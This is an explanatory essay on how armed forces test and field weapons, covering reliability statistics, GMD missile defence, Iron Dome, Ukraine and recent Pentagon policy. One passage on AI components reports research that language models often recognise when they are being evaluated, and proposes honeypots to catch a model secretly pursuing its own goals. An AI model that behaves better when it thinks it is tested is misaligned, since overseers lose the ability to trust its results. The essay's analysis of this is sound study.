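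The drone operator may have had several minutes to study the target before losing the link, which is more than many air defence crews get. Without the link, the operator can't call the drone off if a soldier surrenders or a civilian walks up to the vehicle. A Stinger gunner gives up the same control at launch, although the missile usually reaches its target sooner.

When a drone searches an area and selects its own target, the last human decision is to launch it. Saker, a Ukrainian manufacturer, told the journalist David Hambling in 2023 that its drones had carried out such attacks on a small scale. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for drones locking on to a target a person has chosen, because it comes largely from a company that sells the drones.

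Errors made after the link fails are also especially hard to count. The tracking software may switch from a military lorry to a civilian car beside it, and the operator will not see this because the video has already stopped. Unless a second drone is filming, the crew may learn only that their drone exploded near where they last saw the target.

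## What a test programme can and cannot prove

Many mistakes in combat leave no record, so armed forces have good reason to look for them on test ranges and in simulators. Passing a test shows that a weapon can work, but testers need far more trials than most programmes can afford to show that it will rarely fail. Those trials also have to resemble the war in which the weapon is used.

### Developmental, operational and live fire tests

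In developmental testing, engineers compare a system with its technical specification. For an air defence system, they might measure how far away the radar detects a small target, how often the computer classifies it correctly, and how close the interceptor passes to it. They control the conditions so that they can trace a failure to its cause.

In operational testing, ordinary military users run the system under realistic conditions. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires the main test before full production to use trained operators, equipment built the way the factory will build it, and all the other systems the mission needs. The manufacturer's employees may do only the jobs they would do in real operations. Testers then judge whether a unit can carry out its mission with the system and keep the system running.

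Live fire testing measures whether a weapon destroys its target and whether a vehicle or ship and its crew would survive an attack. The results give little information about whether a crew would choose the right target, because an interceptor that destroys a practice target would also destroy an airliner.

CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, notes that a system's technical measures may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. The classifier in the earlier example would score very well in a developmental test, even though most of its alarms were false when hostile tracks were rare.

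### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a system works in a proportion *R* of its uses, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *R*ⁿ. To claim a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C*, testers need enough trials that a system no better than *R* would pass them all with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

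*R*ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(*R*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the zero-failure rule:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) ÷ ln(*R*)

For 90% reliability at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 28.4, so the system must pass 29 trials without a failure. The table gives the number of trials for higher reliability at the same confidence, and the larger number needed if testers allow one failure.

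| Reliability claimed | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The number of trials needed to demonstrate a given failure rate with 95% confidence, if none of them fail, is about 3 divided by that rate, so demonstrating a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. For 90% reliability, the number is 29. The 95% confidence means that a system whose true reliability was exactly 90% would pass all 29 trials less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system is reliable.

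A short test can miss a serious fault. If a fault occurs in 5% of uses, the chance that it never appears in 20 trials is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Rarer faults are even harder to find. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot shot down about one coalition aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. Testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly sorties under the same conditions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such loss.

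Good systems can also fail under this rule. A system that works 95% of the time exceeds a 90% requirement but has only a 23% chance of completing 29 trials without a failure. Allowing some failures reduces this risk but requires more trials, and each one may use up an interceptor. A Patriot PAC-3 costs about $4 million, so the 299 firings needed to support a 99% claim would cost about $1.2 billion, excluding targets.

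Engineers can fairly object that the formula ignores what was already known about a weapon. Tests of its motor and seeker also provide evidence, as do trials of earlier versions. The Pentagon's instruction encourages testers to combine such data using Bayesian methods, which start with an estimate based on earlier evidence and update it with each new result. If 200 earlier successes counted in full, a 99% claim would need only 99 more. But testers must first decide whether the old data still apply, and the instruction requires them to check whether later hardware or software changes have affected those data.

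Testers can also get more from scarce trials by varying several conditions together, as the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, recommends in its *2025 Annual Report*. With four conditions that each have two settings, such as jamming on or off, 32 trials cover all 16 combinations twice. Testers can then measure the effect of jamming by comparing the 16 trials with jamming to the 16 without it. But if a fault occurs in only one combination, and only half the time, there is a one-in-four chance that it won't appear in either trial of that combination.

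### Why results may not carry over to war

The formula assumes independent trials, but trials on the same day share the weather, the crew, the software and often a batch of missiles. Survey statisticians allow for such clustering by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number in each group and *ρ* measures how similar results within a group are. With 300 trials in groups of ten and a *ρ* of 0.2, the effective number is about 107. As a rough guide, 300 successes would then support a claim of 97% instead of 99%. No correction helps if every trial leaves out the condition that causes a fault. A thousand one-hour runs, for instance, would all have missed the Dhahran clock error.

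Test planners also choose the conditions. Suppose a defence stops 99% of missiles that fly straight and 60% of those that manoeuvre. If one test target in ten manoeuvres, the overall score is about 95%. An enemy who discovers the weakness will send only manoeuvring missiles, and the defence will stop 60% of them. Planners can produce a misleading score like this honestly, since simple targets are cheaper and they can't buy the enemy's newest missiles. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, wants more investment in imitating hypersonic missiles and threats that use AI, and reports gaps in its ability to test long-range weapons that depend on a network.

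Spreading the trials over more conditions helps, but it leaves less evidence about each. If testers divide 299 trials evenly among ten kinds of attack, each kind gets about 30, which supports a claim of only about 90% reliability.

Software often changes after testing, and even a small correction can affect other functions, so the earlier trials strictly apply only to the old version. Testers cannot repeat 299 firings after every update, so they usually rerun some of the tests and analyse what else the change might have affected. Crews may also adjust the equipment in the field, as American crews did with their radars in the Red Sea.

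Crews behave differently on a test range too. They know that a target is coming, often within the hour, and that no airliner is nearby, so they are alert and have good reason to fire. In service, they may watch harmless tracks for weeks. Testers can narrow the difference with long watches, unannounced attacks and plenty of friendly aircraft.

Operational tests before 2003 showed that Patriot misclassified tracks, but nobody tested whether operators would catch the errors. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, now tells testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it.

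Some tests are harder than war because testers can deliberately choose the most difficult cases. A system that fails half of those cases might still do well against an ordinary attack, so a score means little unless the reader knows which cases the testers chose.

### What simulation adds

Testers can use simulations to study cases that would be too expensive or dangerous to stage, such as fifty missiles passing through civilian air traffic. Some simulations are entirely software, while others connect real equipment and crews to simulated targets. GAO has recommended that Pentagon testing policy require digital twins, which are virtual copies of real systems.

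A computer may be able to run 10,000 simulated engagements overnight. If they all succeed, the zero-failure rule appears to support a reliability of 99.97%, but that figure applies only to the simulated weapon in its simulated environment. Extra runs reduce the statistical uncertainty but do not correct errors in the simulation's assumptions. If the programmers assumed that every friendly aircraft answers its IFF challenge, no number of runs would reproduce the loss of the Tornado.

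Testers check a simulation by comparing its predictions with live trials. Under the Pentagon's instruction, they must do this and estimate the remaining uncertainty before they use simulated results in place of live data. Officials then approve the simulation for a particular purpose and range of conditions. But live trials are few. If ten firings all match the predictions, the simulation could still be wrong in up to 26% of cases, at 95% confidence, and it remains unchecked in conditions the firings didn't cover.

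Simulation is better at finding faults than at ruling them out. When a simulated engagement fails, engineers can look for the cause and repeat the case on a range. A simulated success is much weaker evidence, because the model may leave out whatever would have caused a failure.

### Components that learn from examples

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the U.S. Air Force, credits the service with 75 years of rigorous testing, supported by specialist staff and steady funding. But the Air Force had built its test ranges for physical machines, and according to Federal News Network, the study found that it did not yet have the processes or infrastructure to test AI nearly as rigorously as its other weapons.

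The Pentagon has since published more guidance, including the 2024 manual and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The manual does not apply to generative AI, such as language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The Pentagon plans to add both when test methods mature.

Software trained by reinforcement learning is already flying aircraft in trials. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the German company Helsing let its Centaur software control a Gripen fighter in mock combat against a piloted one, with a person on board to supervise. Helsing said the software could gain decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. If testers evaluate such software in the simulator where it learned, they may give it high scores for exploiting the simulator's errors.

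Testers can work out from a written rule which cases to try. If a system classifies anything above a certain speed as a missile, they can test objects just below and just above that speed and infer a good deal about other speeds. A learned component has no threshold that they can read, so they cannot be sure that it will classify two similar images the same way. They also cannot test every possible image, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions.

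Performance can drop sharply in unfamiliar conditions. Patrick Tucker reported in Defense One in 2021 on an experimental Air Force program that recognised missiles in images taken at a slant. When the Air Force gave it images taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, though its reported confidence was 90%. A test that used only slanted images would not have revealed this failure.

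The amount of training data is a poor guide to how well a component will perform. The targeting algorithm of the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, was reportedly trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make less than ten hours of video, and question whether that is enough for a weapon likely to kill people. The comparison is only loosely informative, as they partly concede. Carefully chosen images of different vehicles, seasons and landscapes would teach the algorithm far more than ten hours of film of one road, in which each frame is almost identical to the last.

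One safeguard is to test the component on data that its developers have never seen. The Pentagon's manual requires testers to withhold a set of data for this purpose and to include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. They are supposed to base the set on existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning, so it will mostly cover situations that somebody has already anticipated.

An opponent can also deceive a learned component. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier misread it in about 85% of the frames they filmed from a moving car. Cruder tricks may work too. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre retells an official's story about eight American marines who tried to sneak up on a system that engineers had spent days training to detect people. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one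 dressed as a fir tree, and the system detected none of them. The anecdote has no published data behind it, but it shows how easily a trial with people walking normally could mislead its organisers.

The Pentagon's manual requires live fire tests to include attempts to deceive the AI. Testers cannot use the zero-failure rule to turn the results into a reliability figure, because an enemy does not choose cases at random. A trick that would turn up once in a million random trials might work every time after the enemy learns it.

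Language models raise a further problem, because some can tell a test from ordinary use. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave several models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. Their results imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one of each, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for their human participants. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will not carry over to service. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) therefore recommends "real-world honeypots", realistic situations meant to catch a model secretly pursuing its own goals. The evidence that models recognise tests comes from laboratory studies of language models, not of weapons.

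Armed forces are buying AI agents for command and control. These are programs, usually built on language models, that pursue a goal over many steps and use other software to do so. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them, and found that agents weaken all eight. For example, testers normally assume that their results remain valid until someone changes the system, but an agent that remembers earlier work can behave differently a month later with the same software. Testers also treat repeated trials as independent, although an agent that remembers one trial may carry something from it into the next.

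Richard and colleagues excluded rule-based systems and conventional machine learning from their review, so it does not show that tests of Patriot or Phalanx are equally weak. They think that once the methods mature, testers could support narrow claims even about agents, for example that an agent stays within a defined mission.

### Releasing a weapon in stages

An army may not need to prove a weapon's reliability before deployment if the first uses are few, tightly limited and easy to stop. Suppose a counter-drone gun has passed 59 trials without firing at the wrong object. At 95% confidence, it could still make that error in up to 5% of engagements. The army sends it to one remote base and agrees to withdraw it the first time it fires at the wrong object.

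If the gun then completes 240 correct engagements, it will have 299 successes, enough to claim 99% reliability under those conditions. If its true error rate is 5%, the first error will more likely than not come within 14 engagements, and the army will withdraw the gun. Either way, the army limits the harm without knowing the error rate in advance.

This works only if someone notices the error, which may be hard at night, and can stop the gun before it makes another. In a mass raid, a faulty system could fire at several wrong targets within seconds. A fault in shared software could affect every unit at once, though starting with a single gun at a remote base reduces that danger.

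The army can gather evidence more safely by running new software alongside the crew without letting it fire. The software records what it would have done, and analysts compare this with what each object turned out to be. The earlier example required a classifier that wrongly flagged no more than one harmless track in 50,000. To show this at 95% confidence, the software would have to process about 150,000 harmless tracks without wrongly flagging any. A radar that sees 1,000 aircraft a day would collect that many in five months. Many would be the same scheduled flights, so the evidence would be weaker than that from 150,000 independent tracks, but collecting it would cost far less than 150,000 test flights.

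Limits on use are most reliable when the machine enforces them. The approval rule that failed to protect Flight 752 was not enforced this way. Richard and colleagues recommend that software enforce constraints while a system runs, for example by blocking actions outside an agreed area. They also want approvals to expire under defined conditions, with a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. An approval might lapse after a software update, for example, or when the enemy starts using a new kind of drone.

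Staged release helps least with weapons that are in service for years before a large attack. Peacetime service can show how often a missile defence would wrongly fire at airliners, but gives little evidence of how it would handle fifty real missiles. The army still depends on range tests and simulation for that evidence until the first raid.

The Pentagon's manual already includes much of what staged release requires. Testers must support monitoring of systems in service and look for data drift, where the inputs no longer resemble those the component learned from. They must also support ways to switch off a misbehaving system or return it to an earlier version.

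Practice is less consistent, judging by a GAO survey described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO questioned one official from each of ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring it after deployment. The ten projects, some at an early stage, are a small share of more than 300, so the answers do not give a department-wide rate.

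Monitoring also needs people who can interpret the data and have no stake in the result. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in May 2025 that the operational test office be cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. By February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes.

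## Why armed forces have fielded weapons with limited testing

Officials who field a weapon before its tests are finished tend to give one of four reasons: partial protection is better than none, the enemy will not wait, the weapon cannot be tested realistically until it is in place, or combat is the best test. Each reason includes a prediction about what will happen after fielding, so later events can support or contradict it.

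### The 2002 decision on missile defence

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the American system against intercontinental missiles. Its interceptors stand in silos in Alaska and California, and each carries a kill vehicle, a small guided craft that destroys a warhead in space by colliding with it. President George W. Bush's directive of 16 December 2002, *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense*, ordered the Pentagon to begin deployment in 2004. An interceptor had missed its target five days earlier, bringing the system's record to five hits in eight attempts, according to a table published by the Arms Control Association.

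Federal law requires a major weapon to complete operational testing before the Pentagon buys more than a small initial batch. The administration asked Congress to treat up to 40 missile interceptors, half of them on ships, as part of a research programme. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that the law required testing before a deployment but not before a "test bed", although the test bed would offer some usable defence, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Wants to Field Defenses Without Calling It Deployment*. Senator Dianne Feinstein replied that a deployed missile defence should meet the same standards as any other weapon.

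Pentagon officials also reversed the usual burden of proof. They normally require proof that a new weapon is better than the one it replaces, but the United States had no existing defence against intercontinental missiles. They therefore presumed that a limited but useful system was fit to field unless it had a drawback such as unacceptable danger to its operators, and they did not mention the danger to bystanders.

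Some Democrats suspected that the date had more to do with the presidential election of November 2004. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, one member compared the deadline to sending a child to college on a fixed date whether or not he had finished high school. But the Clinton administration had planned to have 20 interceptors in Alaska by the end of 2005, so the election can explain moving the date forward by only about a year.

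### Whether partial protection was better than none

In December 2002, a reporter asked Rumsfeld how effective the first ten interceptors would be. Rumsfeld said they could deal with a small number of missiles, "which is better than nothing" (Department of Defense, *Defense Department Briefing Transcript*, 2002). He added that he didn't want to oversell them.

Rumsfeld's argument depends on the interceptors working at least some of the time, which the tests were supposed to establish, though one that works half the time is worth having when a missile is on its way. The Pentagon put the first interceptors in their silos in 2004. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor never left the ground. A week after the first failure, Rumsfeld told reporters that the system would soon have a "modest capability" (AFP, *Rumsfeld Says Missile Shield Will Soon Have 'Modest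 Capability'*, 2004).

The table gives the results of intercept tests through 2023, except for a 2007 trial in which the target failed.

| Period | Attempts | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2002, before the decision | 8 | 5 |
| 2004 to 2008 | 5 | 3 |
| 2010 to 2013 | 3 | 0 |
| 2014 to 2023 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 20 | 12 |

Twelve hits in 20 attempts are consistent with a true success rate from 36% to 81%, at 95% confidence. That range is valid only if the tests were alike, but engineers changed the interceptor several times. The four hits since 2014 are encouraging, but by the zero-failure rule they support only a claim that the success rate is at least about 47%.

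After the 2014 test, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Missile Defense* gave a harsher count, with the system failing two-thirds of its tests since the deployment deadline. It apparently did not count a glancing hit in 2006 as a success. It also objected that testers had scripted the conditions to help the system succeed. If so, the hit rate in a real attack could be lower than any of these figures.

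The Pentagon put nearly all of the first 30 interceptors in their silos before their design had hit a target in a test, which is a more serious problem than the count. The second of the two designs missed in both of its 2010 tests and did not hit a target until June 2014. During those years, the usual practice of firing several interceptors at one warhead might not have helped, because they could all have had the same fault.

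In 2004, GAO warned that officials did not fully understand what the system could do, partly because the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, had not explained assumptions such as how many decoys an enemy would use. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* reported in March 2006 that the agency had fielded equipment faster than planned, but delivered less of it and exceeded its $6.7 billion cost goal by about $1 billion. Flight tests were so late that the agency could not verify how well the system performed.

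GAO later blamed the agency's practice of developing, testing and producing the system at the same time, in a passage quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The first interceptors needed extensive refits. The Washington Times (2012) reported that the cost of flight-testing rose from $236 million to $1 billion after testers discovered a design flaw. The Center also reports GAO's finding that building interceptors before testing them contributed to a delay of six and a half years and about $1.75 billion in extra costs.

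The Pentagon's operational test office was more cautious than Rumsfeld but did not oppose him. Its director, Thomas Christie, told Congress in a February 2003 report that the Pentagon had to test weapons the way troops would use them in war. According to the Arms Control Association, he later testified that he wanted more testing of the missile defence system but had seen no technical reason why it could not work, which is much weaker than evidence that it does. By the late 2010s, the office said the system could defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

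A weak defence can also do harm if leaders trust it too much. In July 2006, North Korea test-fired a long-range missile. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Lieutenant General Henry Obering, the head of the Missile Defense Agency, said before and after the launch that his system could shoot the missile down, while Rumsfeld wanted to see a full test first. The deployed interceptor had then never hit a target. In a crisis, a president who shared Obering's confidence could have taken risks that the evidence did not justify.

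### An enemy who will not wait

Bush's directive argued that hostile states were investing heavily in missiles and that the United States should expect "military surprises". Reporters at Rumsfeld's briefing had heard that North Korea might be able to reach the West Coast with a missile by 2004. The concern was reasonable, because North Korea had surprised American analysts in 1998 by firing a three-stage rocket over Japan.

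The threat developed more slowly than officials feared. The missile North Korea launched in July 2006 failed in less than a minute, and the country did not fly an intercontinental missile until July 2017. Officials could not have known this in 2002, but they could have asked how much time skipping tests would save. Rushing led to retrofits and repeated work, so it is doubtful that it produced a reliable defence any sooner.

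Israel had a stronger case for fielding Iron Dome after limited testing, because its enemies were already firing rockets. Hezbollah launched about 4,000 in the 2006 war, and armed groups in Gaza launched thousands more over the next few years. Israel began developing Iron Dome in 2007, and the system shot down rockets on test ranges in 2009 and 2010, including several at once. The air force sent the first battery to Beersheba in March 2011 and described the deployment as a trial. On 7 April, Iron Dome intercepted a rocket heading for Ashkelon, its first success in combat.

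Supporters of early fielding often cite Iron Dome, but before Israel deployed it, the system had already hit the kind of target it would face in service. Israel mainly shortened the operational testing, which it completed in combat.

In November 2012, the Israeli army reported that Iron Dome had made 421 interceptions, with a success rate of about 85%. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued from video footage that the true rate was below 10%. So few people died that his figure is hard to believe, though warnings and shelters also saved lives. Iron Dome has also fired at the wrong targets, launching interceptors at machine-gun fire in 2018 and shooting down an Israeli army drone in 2021.

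Israel could also learn from early fielding much faster than the United States. Iron Dome faced hundreds of rockets within two years, and engineers could see which ones it missed. GMD has never fired at an attacking missile, so its crews and engineers have learned a good deal about maintenance and procedure from its twenty years in silos, but very little about hitting a warhead.

### Tests that need the finished system

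The Heritage Foundation quoted Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the Missile Defense Agency in 2002, as saying, "You can't operationally test a system until you put it in place." Other officials pointed out that the missile defence system covered eight time zones and operated in space, where no test range could reproduce a battle.

Kadish's argument applies to the connections between radars, command posts and silos, which testers could not fully try out until they existed, but it would not apply to the interceptor itself. In December 2004, the interceptor's computer cancelled the launch because of a brief communications fault between on-board components. In February 2005, a support arm in the silo failed to retract. Engineers could have looked for faults like these with only one silo and one interceptor.

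Rumsfeld also compared GMD with Polaris, the first American submarine-launched ballistic missile, and the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defenses* says that Polaris failed five times. But a submarine successfully fired two Polaris missiles from under water in July 1960, several months before the first armed patrol. The engineers learned from the failures and showed that the missile worked before it was deployed, which is roughly what GMD's critics were asking for.

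Rumsfeld's better example was the Predator drone, which American forces used in Afghanistan while it was still in development. They could fly it every day, compare its video with what troops found on the ground, and accept the loss of a few aircraft.

Michael Gilmore, a later director of the test office, said that flight tests of GMD and Aegis had revealed failures that modelling alone would have missed. After three failed intercept attempts in a row, Congress asked the Pentagon how it would fix GMD. The Pentagon replied seven months late, and GAO found the reply too vague for Congress to judge the programme, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

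John Plumb, then the Pentagon's head of space policy, said that the United States should shoot down a missile with the replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, before buying more, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Policy chief warns against ‘ridiculous’ testing aversion for new missile interceptor*. Motor problems have since delayed the programme by 18 months, according to *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026). The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin (2026), still expects to field the interceptor by 2030, and the delay may tempt officials to shorten the testing again.

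### What combat can test

Ukraine lets foreign companies test new weapons in its war. In July 2025 its defence-technology agency, Brave1, launched a scheme under which companies send weapons, train Ukrainian crews (mostly online) and receive reports from the front. Crews find out within days whether a drone can survive jamming, and engineers can sometimes change it within weeks. Ukrainian firms used this kind of feedback to develop cheap interceptor drones, which now bring down many Russian attack drones.

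Combat has also exposed weaknesses in weapons that had passed years of testing. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite navigation, was about 70% effective when Ukrainian gunners first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had learned to jam it, its effectiveness had fallen to about 6%. Patt's example supports testing in combat, because test ranges had not predicted the drop. But combat results can also go out of date within weeks, and a buyer who had relied on the early ones would have badly overestimated the shell.

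When a weapon is tested in combat, soldiers suffer the consequences if it fails. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the Altius attack drones the American company Anduril supplied to Ukraine crashed and missed their targets so often that Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024.

The war also exposes some errors much more readily than others. A crew soon learns when a drone has got through, but may never learn that it fired at a false track. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so an air defence system could operate there for years without having to tell an airliner from a target. It would also encounter few friendly military aircraft. A Ukrainian member of parliament claimed that a Patriot shot down one of the country's first F-16s in August 2024, but the air force has not confirmed this.

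Russia kept much of its own airspace open to civilian flights. On 25 December 2024, during a Ukrainian drone attack on Grozny, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijani airliner that was trying to land there. It crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that two Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft. Russian crews had nearly three years of combat experience by the time of the crash, but they had gained much of it where no airliners were flying.

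### Faults that enter before testing begins

Testing late can be as risky as testing too little. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Machine Failing* that many military accidents begin with how armed forces buy software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and its users mostly don't see it until the final tests. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive, so the armed forces field the software anyway and expect crews to cope with its problems.

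Ding describes three ways this method can lead to accidents. Engineers who have little contact with operators produce confusing controls and displays. They also fail to foresee how people will use the equipment, as with the Patriot computer that ran for 100 hours at Dhahran. Finally, testers may discover a fault too late to fix it properly, as happened before the Patriot accidents of 2003.

USS *Vincennes* is one of Ding's cases. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, wanted the system's display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending and how fast. His managers objected that space was short, that operators might get too much information, and that the radar could not measure height precisely enough. RCA left the indicator out, so operators had to work this out in their heads by comparing altitudes from different moments. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy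 had reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

The indicator might have prevented the shootdown of Iran Air 655, although the air-warfare adviser did not check the altitude on his own screen. Three weeks after the shootdown, GAO reported that earlier Aegis tests had been unrealistic because crews could predict roughly when and from where the simulated attacks would come. GAO had done its interviews before the shootdown, so its criticism did not rely on hindsight.

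Ding's clearest case is the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore in August 2017. Ten sailors died in the collision. The Navy had replaced the ship's mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own specialists in how people use equipment. In the backup mode that the captain preferred, sailors at different stations could take over the steering, and the crew lost track of who had control. Crews the Navy surveyed afterwards overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The Navy could have learned this at very little cost by surveying them before the purchase.

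Ding contrasts these accidents with Kessel Run, a U.S. Air Force software unit that develops programs in short cycles with the people who use them. Its planning tool helped the Air Force fly more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in August 2021. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the team repaired it within 12 hours.

The case studies make Ding's explanation plausible, but they cannot show how much the waterfall method raises the accident rate. Most American military software of the period was built with that method, including software that never contributed to an accident, and Ding does not compare that software with the software that did. He has only one case of the alternative, and he acknowledges that it covers a single mission in which an error would probably have diverted an aircraft instead of killing anyone. He also doubts that continuous changes would suit nuclear command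 systems.

His argument supports early contact with users, which is different from early fielding. Soldiers can try a prototype in a simulator or an exercise long before it carries live missiles. The Pentagon fielded GMD early and still learned of its faults too late to avoid expensive refits, because it had already built the interceptors. The Navy's $55 million of Aegis repairs since the *Gettysburg* shootdown also came after the software was in service.

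### Less testing and faster approval

In May 2025, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He cited an internal review that had found redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed called the cuts reckless. CNN reported that the office had recently decided to oversee the testing of Golden Dome, but the timing alone does not show that this decision led to the cuts.

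The savings are small compared with what a missed fault can cost. GAO attributed an extra $1.75 billion partly to building interceptors before testing them, and that sum equals almost six years of the savings. A larger test office would not necessarily have prevented the expense, because officials can still field a weapon after the office warns them about it. Christie's office existed in 2003, and the Pentagon went ahead despite his caution.

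In autumn 2026, Hegseth also changed the approval rules for counter-drone weapons. According to a Pentagon announcement reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, a memorandum instructs officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to reuse relevant test data and earlier approvals for comparable decisions. Officials may grant interim or conditional approval when testing supports a finding of low or manageable risk. If they do not act within 30 days, the requesting unit notifies the Secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days.

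Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected version of the guidance on 5 November. The corrections mainly changed which lawyers handle the reviews. Officials must record each delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

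Under the memorandum, interim approval still depends on test results. The armed services may skip a second safety review only if the system, configuration and use are the same and no material change has created a new risk. The memorandum does not change the rules for using the weapons, including the law on protecting military sites from drones, or authorise compromises on public safety. It is therefore narrower than a waiver of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

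Its weak points are the words "comparable" and "manageable". A desert base where a gun performed well might seem comparable to a base beside a busy airport, where far more of the tracks are harmless. The reporting rule also pushes officials towards approval, because those who refuse a request must explain themselves to the task force, while the announcement mentions no similar report from those who approve one. Officials have good reason to count the risk of delay, since drones can kill people while an application waits, but they would make better decisions if they had to write down the risk of fielding the weapon as well.

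On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. In his view, Ukraine shows the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants to connect military users directly with companies and give front-line units more say over spending, which would provide much of the early contact that Ding recommends.

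The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet and needs legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a 30 November memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. The deadlines Vincent lists cover guidance, careers, talks with Congress and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

Failures in recent trials suggest that testing will be needed. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one uncrewed boat had stalled during a U.S. Navy test off California and another had run over it. In an earlier incident, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing the support boat's captain into the water. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that more than a dozen boats using Anduril's software had failed to carry out commands in a Navy exercise in May 2025. Anduril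 replied that such problems are typical of weapons development and are not signs of fundamental flaws in its technology.

Anduril has a point, because a test that never produces a failure is probably too easy. These failures involved movement and communication, not target selection, and the Navy found them before it depended on the boats in combat. They would count against early fielding only if the Navy bought or deployed many of the boats before anyone fixed the faults.

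### Six lives a month against one airliner

Suppose a counter-drone system near a city would save six lives a month but might shoot down an airliner with 150 people aboard. If the chance of that is 1% a month, the expected loss is 1.5 lives, and fielding the system saves 4.5 lives a month on balance. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 7.5 lives, and fielding costs 1.5 more lives than it saves. The break-even point is:

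6 ÷ 150 = 4% a month

Under the zero-failure rule, testers would need 74 months without an error to show, at 95% confidence, that the monthly risk of an error is below 4%. Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 months, or almost 25 years. If the radar detects 30,000 harmless aircraft a month, the break-even risk is roughly one mistake in 735,000 aircraft, which is more aircraft than any ordinary test programme flies.

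People would also die while officials waited for certainty. Suppose officials think the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. Fielding the system now would save an average of 1.5 lives a month. If they knew the true risk, they would field the system only if it was 1%, which would save an average of 2.25 lives a month. Over five years, fielding immediately would save 90 lives. Testing first would save more only if it established the true risk in less than 20 months, because 2.25 lives a month over the remaining 40 months also comes to 90.

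On these figures, the acceptable delay is a third of the time the system will be useful. In a war expected to last six months, testing would have to settle the question within two months. "The enemy will not wait" is therefore a much better reason to limit testing during a war than in peacetime preparations like those of 2002.

Testers can gather this evidence faster by running the software at many sites without letting it fire. Twenty sites would provide 100 months of data in five months. If the software never tried to engage an airliner in that time, the probability that the true risk was 5% would fall from 50% to about 2%. This estimate assumes each site provides independent evidence, which is only partly true because they all run the same software. It also leaves out the crew, who might stop some mistakes or make others.

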